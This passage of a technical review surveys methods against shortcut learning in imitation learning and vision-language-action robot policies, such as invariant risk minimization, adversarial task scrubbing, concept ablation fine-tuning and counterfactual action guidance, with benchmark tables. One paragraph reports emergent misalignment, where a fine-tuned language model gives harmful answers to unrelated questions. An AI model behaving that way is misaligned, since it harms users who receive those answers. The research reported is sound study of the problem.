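A simplified calculation shows how the penalty works. If the label and both cues are each +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, the best rule that uses only colour predicts ±0.7, and the best rule that uses only shape predicts ±0.5.

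| Rule | Loss in the two environments | Slopes | IRMv1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.65 + 0.37 | 0.14 and −0.14 | 1.02 + 0.039λ |
| Shape | 0.75 + 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 1.50 |

Without the penalty, the training objective is lower for a classifier that uses colour than for one that uses shape, and this reverses once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 12. In the actual experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given greyscale digits reached 73.0% at test.

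### What links stability to causes

Arjovsky and colleagues treat each environment as the result of an intervention on the same causal system. The interventions may change almost anything except how the target depends, on average, on its direct causes. Under this assumption, a predictor is stable across all possible environments exactly when it uses only those direct causes. For example, rewiring the brake lamp changes how the lamp relates to braking, but drivers still brake for pedestrians.

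The training data contain only a few of the possible environments. Across these, the unwanted cue's correlation with the action has to vary while the true cause's relation to the action stays the same. Two random halves of one dataset do not differ systematically, so every correlation looks stable. If drivers in one city brake later than drivers in another, the relation between the true cause and braking also varies, and the true cause looks unstable.

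Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, and d others have a relationship that changes with the environment. If the features combine linearly and there are more than d environments, IRM's best solution uses only the fixed features. With d or fewer environments, its best solution generally relies on changeable features and has a lower training loss than the solution that uses only the fixed ones.

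To see why, suppose two changeable features have the same spread everywhere. For positive examples, their averages are 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature's average changes, but their sum looks stable because it averages 4 in both environments. In a third environment, where the averages for positive examples are −1 and −2, the sum would predict the wrong label. Training on that environment as well would reveal that the sum is unstable, because no combination of the two features is stable across all three.

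Colored MNIST is favourable by this count because it has two environments and only one changeable feature. A robot's camera images vary in lighting, background, viewpoint and much else, and few robot datasets have a separate environment for each of these.

For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can almost satisfy the penalty and still fail. It uses only the fixed features on inputs that resemble the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. It therefore matches the correct predictor on almost all the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in a sufficiently different environment. If the correlation reverses there, its accuracy can be close to zero. Ruling this out requires training environments that roughly cover the range of possible environments, and with those, ordinary training should do about as well. The proof doesn't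 show that training will find such a predictor.

### From classifiers to policies

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) added the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation methods. The penalty generally did not help, and it made training less stable. They point out that IRM ignores the effect of each action on later states.

ICIL splits each observation into a part that all environments share and a part specific to one environment. The policy receives only the shared part. A second network predicts the environment from the shared part, and the encoder, the network that produces this part, is trained to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. Other loss terms make the two parts independent, require them to predict the next observation together, and keep the policy close to states that the expert visited.

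To hide the environment, ICIL needs the features to be equally common in every environment, whereas IRM requires a stable relationship between the features and the action. If one city has more pedestrians than another, an encoder that completely hides the city must also discard some information about pedestrians. Arjovsky and colleagues had criticised matching features across environments for this reason. Bica and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that the environments differ only in nuisance variables. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders.

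One experiment tested ICIL on records of intensive-care patients, with 2,000 in each of three environments. The researchers added variables that equalled the doctor's decision about mechanical ventilation with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.8 at test. ICIL matched 85.5% of the test decisions, compared with 78.3% for behavioural cloning, 79.1% for cloning with the IRMv1 penalty and 79.4% for the best other method. ICIL also did best on four simulated control tasks. In every experiment, the researchers made the environments differ in the way ICIL assumes. They also could not check whether ICIL's decisions would have helped the patients.

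### A second network as an opponent

If the designer can name the unwanted factor, the second network can predict that factor instead of the environment. This is adversarial removal. An encoder E turns the observation into features, a policy head F predicts the action from them, and an adversary D tries to recover the unwanted factor:

min over E and F, max over D: (error of F) − α · (error of D)

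Training the adversary D lowers its error in predicting the factor from the features, and training the encoder E raises that error. If even the best possible adversary does no better than guessing, the features contain no information about the factor.

Wen and colleagues used adversarial training to stop policies from copying their past actions. The adversary tries to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. Because successive actions are usually similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information about the right action now. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the expert's current action as an extra input, so the encoder only has to remove information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already provide.

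They combined the adversary with an information bottleneck, a penalty on the total amount of information that the encoder passes on. Average rewards on three of their six simulated robots show the contribution of each part:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Bottleneck only | 473 | 962 | 1,260 |
| Bottleneck and ordinary adversary | 322 | 1,310 | 795 |
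| Bottleneck and adversary given the current action | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

On HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the bottleneck combined with the better adversary, even though the bottleneck doesn't target the previous action. On Hopper, most of the gain required the adversary that sees the current action. Without the bottleneck, this adversary raised Hopper's reward to 683, even though the error on held-out demonstrations was about ten times that of cloning. A new network trained on the resulting features and the current action predicted the previous action no better than was possible from the current action alone, so the adversary had removed the features' extra information about the previous action.

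These robots reported their joint positions as numbers. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement with camera images and described the problem as open.

### Hiding whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes OREO, a method for images that does not need the unwanted cue to be named. It first trains a network to compress images into a limited set of codes, so that patches showing similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. During behavioural cloning, it picks each code with probability one half and hides every patch that has a picked code. Ordinary dropout hides individual units, so neighbouring units may still show the same object.

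The tests used 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. OREO averaged 105.6% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. Plain cloning averaged 73.2%, dropout 79.0%, and DropBlock, which hides random square blocks, 91.7%. The medians for OREO and DropBlock were much closer, at 51.2% and 49.8%, so a few games account for much of the difference in their averages. In the driving simulator CARLA, success on routes with moving obstacles rose from 18% to 30%.

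OREO makes it harder for a policy to depend on any single object, whether that object is a cause or a nuisance variable. It does not identify which objects matter, and its designers say it infers no causal relations. The trained policy still receives the whole image and can use an unwanted cue.

### How viewpoint takes over from the instruction

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to VLAs. They reused Xing and colleagues' setup, in which each of two LIBERO tasks has its own camera viewpoint, and tested the policies with the viewpoints swapped.

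In the experiments, the training data alone did not determine whether a policy followed the instruction or the viewpoint. With the largest difference in viewpoint, the vision-language-action model π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint rather than the instruction in 99% of the swapped trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, produced the SmolVLA variant most prone to following the viewpoint.

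To see this inside the model, Gerigk and colleagues took the internal vector from which a VLA computes its action and averaged it for each of the two training combinations. They then paired the training images with the other task's instruction and compared the new vectors with those averages:

margin = (distance to the average with the same instruction − distance to the average with the same viewpoint) / distance between the averages

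A positive margin means that the action is closer to the one associated with the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot followed the shortcut. A designer can therefore use the margin as a warning of shortcut-following without running the robot, at least when they already suspect a particular cue.

The researchers also blocked the action's access to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. Visual information pushed the action towards the viewpoint in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers, but in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

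### Task scrubbing

Their remedy, task scrubbing, attaches a small classifier to the visual features just before they enter the language model. The classifier averages the features from all cameras and predicts which task the robot is performing. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

but the gradient of the second term changes sign as it passes back into the visual part of the network. The classifier therefore learns to identify the task, while the visual part learns to make this harder. If the visual part is frozen, as in SmolVLA, the method adds a small trainable layer to it.

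The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Success, viewpoints swapped | Followed the viewpoint | Success, viewpoints as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |

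For π0, scrubbing eliminated the shortcut with almost no downside. The averages for π0.5 combine two seeds for which scrubbing worked with a third for which the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. SmolVLA improved by 63 points although it had never attempted the wrong task, so scrubbing must also help in some other way, perhaps by making movements less sensitive to the viewpoint.

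In a second simulator, the background colour indicated whether to place a block on the left or right. Scrubbing raised π0's success rate with swapped backgrounds from 0% to 62% and lowered its rate with the original backgrounds from 94% to 85%. π0.5's success rate rose from 0% to 39% with swapped backgrounds but fell from 97% to 57% with the original ones.

The real-robot test closely resembles the earlier example of the coloured blocks. A two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, and in the 200 demonstrations green cups always went right and purple cups always went left. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. Success rates with the cues swapped were:

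| Cue | Model | Without scrubbing | With scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA with an older backbone | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA with an older backbone | 0% | 100% |

Success with the original cues changed by at most five points. Each figure comes from a single training run and 40 trials. The real-robot tests did not include π0 or π0.5, the model that scrubbing had harmed most.

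The simulated results look somewhat better than a new user should expect, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each model and simulator, using one seed and partly according to success with the cues swapped. The values ranged from 0.175 to 12. Tuning w this way requires staging the swapped scenes, and a user who can do that might record demonstrations in them instead. The real-robot results are fairer in this respect, because those experiments reused the values of w from LIBERO.

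All the experiments used only two paired tasks, where the image should give no information about which task to perform. In a larger dataset, the image often rightly narrows the choice, since a robot cannot open a drawer in a scene that has none. A classifier that predicts the task would then penalise features that reveal the drawer, and nobody yet knows how much this would hurt the policy.

### The cue is still in the features

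During training, the adversarial classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, as it should if scrubbing removes the cue. But simple linear classifiers that Gerigk and colleagues trained on the finished policies could still identify the task from the visual features, so the cue had not been removed.

Gerigk and colleagues attribute the result to unstable visual features. These features keep changing during training to evade the classifier, so the part of the network that predicts actions cannot use them to identify the task and relies instead on the instruction, which stays the same. As evidence, they compared how far the internal action vector moves when the instruction changes with how far it moves when the viewpoint changes. The share of movement due to the instruction rose sharply with scrubbing.

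Another of their experiments shows that this share is weak evidence about behaviour. They dropped the adversary and directly penalised attention from the action to the image, which raised the instruction's share above 90% in every model tested. In SmolVLA, the penalty worked nearly as well as scrubbing, with 67% success when the viewpoints were swapped. But π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of swapped trials and succeeded in 3%, while π0.5 followed it in 79% and never succeeded. Attention weights do not capture every route information can take. For example, the network's representation of the instruction may already contain information from the image.

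Randomly disturbing the visual features during training, without any classifier, would test the instability explanation more directly. If it worked equally well, the adversary would be unnecessary.

### Removing a concept while a language model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses a fixed restriction instead of a moving opponent. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues applied it to language models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses CAFT as a comparison, sets out the procedure:

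1. Fine-tune the model on the task and record how its internal activations differ from those of the original.
2. Find the main directions of this difference, or use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features.
3. Interpret the directions and select the ones that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations at selected layers.
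5. Stop removing them when the model goes into use.

If the columns of the matrix Q are the unwanted directions, each at right angles to the others and of length one, step 4 replaces the activation vector h with

h − QQᵀh

For a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (2, 1), the component along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction. This is an intervention in the strict sense because it sets the component to zero whatever the input. But it intervenes on the network rather than the world, and it works only as well as the chosen directions capture the concept.

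Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced these answers tenfold without lowering performance on the training task. They also found that CAFT can reduce reliance on a spurious cue present in every fine-tuning example. The fine-tuning data contain no evidence against such a cue, so that evidence has to come from the person who chooses which directions to remove.

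An earlier version of the method, described in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), gave mixed results. It completely eliminated a spurious gender cue, but succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios on a task where the model saw two multiple-choice questions and had to learn which one to answer.

### When the penalty removes useful features

A penalty can also suppress causes that the policy needs. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse this for penalties on a model's weights. They divide the inputs into causes the designer has identified, causes nobody has identified, and shortcuts. Common penalties treat unidentified causes and shortcuts alike, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

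Suppose that the right output is the sum of two unidentified causes, U₁ + U₂, and that a shortcut S equals this sum throughout the training data. A model that puts weight a on each cause and b on the shortcut fits perfectly whenever a + b = 1, so the penalty decides between the solutions:

| Penalty | Quantity to minimise | Weight on each cause | Weight on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2a + b, for weights of zero or more | 0 | 1 |
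| L2 | 2a² + b² | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Causal-effect penalty | 2a² + 1,000b² | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The L1 penalty favors one large weight over two, so the model relies on the shortcut. The L2 penalty spreads the weight but leaves the model mostly dependent on the shortcut. The third penalty divides each squared weight by an estimate of that input's causal effect. It succeeds here because someone supplied estimates of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for the causes, the values Hong and colleagues used in their simulations. If the estimates were wrong, the penalty could suppress a cause.

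In simulations with a linear model, all the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with identified causes, but only the causal-effect penalty worked when it correlated with unidentified ones. In a multilayer neural network, the penalties were less effective even when the shortcut correlated only with identified causes. On a set of sentence pairs where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce the words' influence also made the predictions worse.

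Hong and colleagues did not study adversarial training, but Wen and colleagues found a similar loss with their ordinary adversary. On Hopper without the bottleneck, it raised the error in predicting the expert's next action to 0.0146, compared with 0.0095 for the adversary that saw the current action. The same cause may explain the drops in π0.5's success under its original training conditions, but so could unstable training.

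## Why do robot policies ignore parts of their input, and does counterfactual correction help?

Task scrubbing changes training so that a policy relies less on the viewpoint. In another approach, researchers ask what the policy would have done in the same scene without the instruction. They use this counterfactual either as a training signal or to correct the policy's movements while it runs.

### How much a robot can do without instructions

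*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested three VLAs on the standard LIBERO tasks with and without the written instruction. The table gives success rates, with a separate column for LIBERO-Goal, the only one of the four suites where every task starts from the same scene.

| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
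| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

If a scene has only appeared with one task, doing that task is a policy's best guess even without an instruction. A high score on standard LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained a policy without instructions. It succeeded on 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials in the three other LIBERO suites, but on only 9.8% in LIBERO-Goal. On RoboCasa, a simulated set of 24 kitchen tasks, it succeeded on 44.7%, compared with 47.8% for the same network trained with instructions. These results reflect the data more than the policy, because outside LIBERO-Goal the image is nearly enough to identify the task.

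### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether policies ignore language instructions. Its 50 tasks keep LIBERO's scene layouts but change the instruction to something else the robot could do there, such as picking up an object that was only in the background during training. The benchmark also measures how often the robot carries out the scene's original task instead.

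| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |

Some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill, since a robot that has never grasped a box may fumble it. π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of trials, more than twice as often as it completed the task. But when Fang and colleagues removed the original target from 15 of the scenes, π0.5's success rate in those scenes rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policy could often do the new task when the familiar object wasn't there to divert it, though the less cluttered scenes may account for part of the improvement.

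### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), needs no change to the policy's weights. It predicts each movement twice, with the instruction (a_cond) and without it (a_uncond), and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + w · (a_cond − a_uncond)

Suppose a familiar object stands on the right and the instruction asks for one on the left. Without the instruction, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the right. With it, the policy moves 1 cm to the right, so the instruction's effect is −3 cm, too weak to reverse the direction. Scaling this effect by w = 1.5 gives a corrected movement of 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5 cm, or half a centimetre to the left. Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and w = 3 gives −5 cm, which may overshoot. If the instruction has no effect, the difference is zero and no value of w helps.

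The simpler version of CAG obtains a_uncond by giving the same policy a blank instruction. With w = 1.5, it raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%. Obtaining a_uncond from a second model trained on images alone raised success to 21.7%. Completions of the original task fell much further, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so many of the runs that CAG diverted from the original task did not complete the new one. The other policies gained less. With the second model, π0 rose from 9.6% to 10.4% and OpenVLA-OFT from 0.4% to 2.1%.

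On a real arm, Fang and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative. CAG raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average. For four of the alternative tasks, they also varied the number of demonstrations, with ten runs per task:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
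| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations per task helped more than the correction did, and using both worked best. Recording demonstrations is therefore the better first step when the missing tasks are known and someone has a few minutes to record them.

### Making the comparison during training

LangForce builds the comparison into training. It adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the vision-language model and passes only their outputs to the network that generates movements. In this kind of model, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the position of the queries determines what they can contain:

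- In the order image, queries, instruction, they contain information from the image alone.
- In the order image, instruction, queries, they contain information from both.

The network learns to predict the expert's movement from each version, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The image-only prediction does not update the shared vision-language model, so it cannot teach that model the shortcut. A third term in the objective is meant to reward actions that reveal which instruction the robot received:

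log p(instruction | image, action) − log p(instruction | image)

If two instructions are equally likely given the image, and the action shows which one applies, this equals log 1 − log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the image already determines the instruction, both terms are zero, so the objective is least informative for the datasets in which the shortcut is strongest.

The implementation also differs from the formula, because Lian and colleagues replace the action with the queries from the image-only version. Those queries are computed from the image, so they carry no information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. In effect, the term trains the model to predict the wording of the instruction from the image. This could still help by preserving the model's language ability. After ordinary robot training, the base model answered a mathematics question with gibberish, while the LangForce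 version solved it.

On SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The queries alone gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the new training procedure. Lian and colleagues took the simulated baseline figures from other publications, which makes small differences unreliable. On a real arm, LangForce picked and placed vegetables correctly in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the base model. With a block of an unseen colour, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the base model and 7 for π0.5. Only the version with both inputs runs on the robot, so the method adds no computation there.

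### CofactVLA

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines fine-tuning with two corrections, one to the movement and one to the features used to generate it. It starts from π0.5, which generates a movement by adjusting random numbers in small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. CofactVLA adds a branch that masks the instruction, which gives a second velocity for the same scene.

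The first correction splits the ordinary velocity v_c into a part that lies along the masked velocity v_u and a part at right angles to it, v_⊥. It then adds more of the second part:

v_⊥ = v_c − (v_c · v_u / |v_u|²) v_u

v = v_c + 2v_⊥

If velocities are written as (right, forward), with v_u = (4, 0) and v_c = (1, 2), then the part of v_c along v_u is (1, 0), which leaves v_⊥ = (0, 2). The corrected velocity is (1, 2) + 2 × (0, 2) = (1, 6). CAG with w = 1.5 would give (−0.5, 3).

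The rightward component is still 1, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe this step as removing the visual bias. The formula leaves the part that the two velocities share unchanged and triples the rest. If the requested object stood directly opposite the familiar one, so that v_c = (1, 0), there would be no perpendicular part to triple and the correction would have no effect. Real movements have many more dimensions, so this case should be rare.

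The second correction modifies the internal features of two late layers. It finds directions in which the features vary more without the instruction than with it, treats these as visual bias, and removes 15% of each feature vector's component along them. It resembles concept ablation fine-tuning, but selects the directions with a statistic instead of having a person choose them. The proof that these directions contain only the bias assumes that useful and unwanted information lie in separate directions and that the features vary most along the unwanted ones.

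### What CofactVLA's results show

On standard LIBERO, CofactVLA succeeded in 98.5% of trials, compared with 97.0% for its base model, 98.0% for a version with only the movement correction, and 97.5% for a version with CAG in place of that correction. The paper mentions ten episodes, presumably for each of the 40 tasks, which would make the gain over the base model about six episodes in 400. Standard LIBERO is also a poor test of instruction following, as the results without instructions show.

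LIBERO-Plus is harder. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes it as 10,030 single-trial variants of the LIBERO tasks that alter the camera, robot, wording, lighting, background, image noise or object layout. CofactVLA scored 69.1%, the highest total in its table, which includes π0 at 53.6% but leaves out π0.5, the model CofactVLA is built on.

Other groups have measured π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. In *CogACT2* (2026), a version fine-tuned only on LIBERO scored 84.4%, about 15 points more than CofactVLA, and did better on all seven kinds of change. Chance cannot explain such a gap over 10,030 trials, but differences in fine-tuning may, because CofactVLA trained for only 6,000 steps and may have started from a weaker baseline than the released π0.5 policy. The CofactVLA paper does not report a LIBERO-Plus score for π0.5 fine-tuned in the same way without the corrections, so its result on that benchmark is not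 evidence that the corrections improve robustness.

The real-robot results are much stronger. Each of the four tasks had about 100 demonstrations and 100 trials. Success rose from 71.0% for π0.5 to 90.8% in familiar scenes, and from 23.5% to 75.8% in altered scenes. π0.5's success at moving a tennis ball between plates fell from 100% to zero when the researchers changed the plates and covered the table with a checked cloth.

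These alterations added distracting objects, changed the surroundings or reworded the instruction. None required the robot to do a different task in a familiar scene, as LIBERO-CF does. The experiment therefore shows that CofactVLA performs better under a changed appearance, but not whether it follows new instructions. The paper also reports no real-robot tests of the separate components, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

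### Is the image's influence a back-door path?

Zhang, Wu and colleagues justify their method with a causal graph. In it, the image influences a "visual confounder", such as a familiar layout, which in turn influences the action:

image → visual confounder → action

The path they call a back-door path begins with an arrow out of the image, but a back-door path from the image must begin with an arrow into it. The supposed confounder is a mediator. The graph has no back-door path from the instruction either, because no arrow enters the instruction.

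A real common cause does exist, outside the network. Whoever collected the demonstrations chose a task, and that choice determined both the scene and the instruction:

image ← chosen task → instruction → action

This is a back-door path, but a policy that sees both inputs blocks it by conditioning on the instruction. However, positivity fails because most scenes come with only one instruction, and rearranging velocities cannot supply the missing scene-instruction pairs. Glossop and colleagues' CAST adds these pairs to the data.

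Hiding the instruction is an intervention on the network's input, and it correctly measures what the network does without an instruction. Labeling the result as bias is questionable, because although the policy may head for the wrong object, it may also lower the gripper to table height and steer around an obstacle, which the robot needs to do in any case.

### Instructions carry a shortcut too

CAG and CofactVLA both treat the image as the source of the shortcut and the instruction as the remedy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that this fits only some models. They kept five LIBERO scenes unchanged but asked for an object other than the usual target. Each requested object had been a target in other scenes during training, where it had stood in a different place. The researchers then recorded where the gripper first closed:

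| Model | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 79% | 1% |

The first three models follow a scene shortcut, in which the scene determines the movement whatever the instruction. The three π models follow an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction does change the movement but sends the arm to a position remembered from training. When asked for the butter, the arm goes to where the butter was in training, even if something else is there now.

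This seems to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where π0.5 mostly repeated the scene's original task. The choice of instructions may explain the difference, because many LIBERO-CF tasks name objects that were never targets in training. The policy has no memorized location for these objects, so it may rely on the scene instead.

A policy that reaches for the wrong place may still be tracking the object. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved an object, π0.5's internal attention from the object's name to the image followed it to the new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not follow the object. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) similarly found that several policies kept recoverable information about the newly requested target but often failed to move towards it.

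### Two pathways with opposite effects

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action through the network's representation of the image (the grounding pathway) or without passing through the image (the direct pathway). Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each pathway in 200 trials on the Position test of LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO. This test swaps the positions of the target and another object but keeps the instruction the same.

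| Blocked pathway | Reached the moved target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 8 |

The count of reaches excludes two of the five tasks because the moved target stood in another object's old place, where the arm might have gone out of habit. The researchers counted completions in all five tasks, so completions can outnumber reaches.

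Grounding can guide the arm, but the direct pathway usually overrides it. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct with the direct pathway blocked, because both pathways lead the arm to the same place when nothing has moved, so ordinary testing could not have revealed the conflict.

Another experiment changed only what the direct pathway carried. The target was the orange juice. When the pathway carried another object's instruction, 16 of 50 first grasps went to that object's old location. None went there when the pathway carried the original instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct pathway carries the remembered location.

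### Correcting each pathway separately

Pathway-separated guidance (PSG) turns these tests into a correction. It measures each pathway's effect as the change in velocity when that pathway is blocked, then strengthens the grounding effect v_g and removes the direct effect v_d:

v_g = v − v(grounding blocked)

v_d = v − v(direct blocked)

corrected velocity = v + 5v_g − v_d

Suppose an object has moved left, but the policy moves the arm right at a velocity of 2. Blocking the grounding pathway raises the velocity to 2.5, so v_g = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Blocking the direct pathway lowers it to 0.5, so v_d = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The corrected velocity is 2 + 5 × (−0.5) − 1.5 = −2, so the arm moves left.

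CAG would make this worse. If the two effects add up, the instruction as a whole contributes −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the velocity is 1 without the instruction and 2 with it. With w = 1.5, CAG gives a velocity of 1 + 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 2.5, which takes the arm to the old place faster.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared both corrections on the same π0.5 model. The table gives task success:

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
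|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, target moved (Object suite) | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, target moved (three suites) | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new instruction | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus, new layout | 85.8% | 75.9% | 82.5% |
| LIBERO-CF (three suites) | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |

CAG helps when the instruction changes, the problem Fang and colleagues designed it for, but on average it does not help when the object moves. For the alphabet soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the lost grasps went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been. The two methods do about equally well on LIBERO-CF, and both somewhat reduce performance on LIBERO-Plus layouts.

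The gain from 16.6% to 40.8% comes partly from tuning, because the researchers chose the weights 5 and 1 on tasks that included some of the test scenes. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting position with the tuning set, success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. All the tests were in simulation. Comparisons between papers that use LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus also need care, because both benchmarks have needed repairs. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected loader for LIBERO-PRO, and *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reruns every LIBERO-Plus variant with a repaired instruction.

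How well these corrections work depends on how accurate their causal graphs are. CAG assumes that the instruction has a single, helpful effect, so it amplifies whatever the instruction does, including the retrieval of an old location. PSG separates this into two effects and does better where they conflict, but its graph is also a simplification. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that the direct pathway is not inherently a shortcut, because its effect depends on what the policy has learned. When the instruction was to turn off the stove, PSG lowered success from 94% to 76%, although the results do not separate the effects of its two changes on that task. PSG also relies on amplifying grounding, which some policies lack. In π0, whose attention does not follow moved objects, PSG produced 6 correct reaches and no successes in 500 trials.

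### Changing the policy or correcting it as it runs

The methods also differ in when they act, which affects what they cost and what they can fix.

| Method | Training needed | Extra computation on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| CAG, same model | None | A second prediction |
| CAG, image-only model | A second model | A second prediction and about twice the memory |
| PSG | None | Two further predictions at each step |
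| CofactVLA | Fine-tuning | A branch without the instruction |
| LangForce | Fine-tuning | None |

In Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, CAG raised the time per prediction from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. An operator can add such a correction to an existing policy and switch it off later, but it can only reweight what the policy has already learned. The name "barbecue sauce" did not direct π0.5's attention to the right object, and with PSG the policy still never reached for that object.

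Fine-tuning the policy can make up for the cruder graph. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the same extrapolation formula as CAG, and Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it with a version of π0.5 that the method's developers had fine-tuned. With moved targets in the Object suite, it succeeded in 54.8% of trials, compared with 40.8% for PSG and 16.4% for CAG on the released model. It also completed the barbecue sauce task in 86% of trials. The comparison does not include the fine-tuned policy without guidance, so it does not show whether the formula contributed to these results.

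## Do the gains hold outside the benchmarks?

Most of the results so far come from the designers of each method, and many of their tests change exactly the cue that the method targets. How well such gains carry over to new conditions depends partly on what the designers knew about the test. The table lists four kinds of test, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What changes | What else could explain a gain |
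|---|---|---|
| New split | The examples, but not the conditions | A shortcut that works in both splits |
| Known cue reversed | The link between the right action and a cue chosen in advance | Knowledge of which cue changes, and how |
| Unannounced shift | Something that played no part in design or tuning | Chance, or a poorly tuned baseline |
| Independent test | Other people run the comparison, or the system is in real use | Little, if the test is large and fair |

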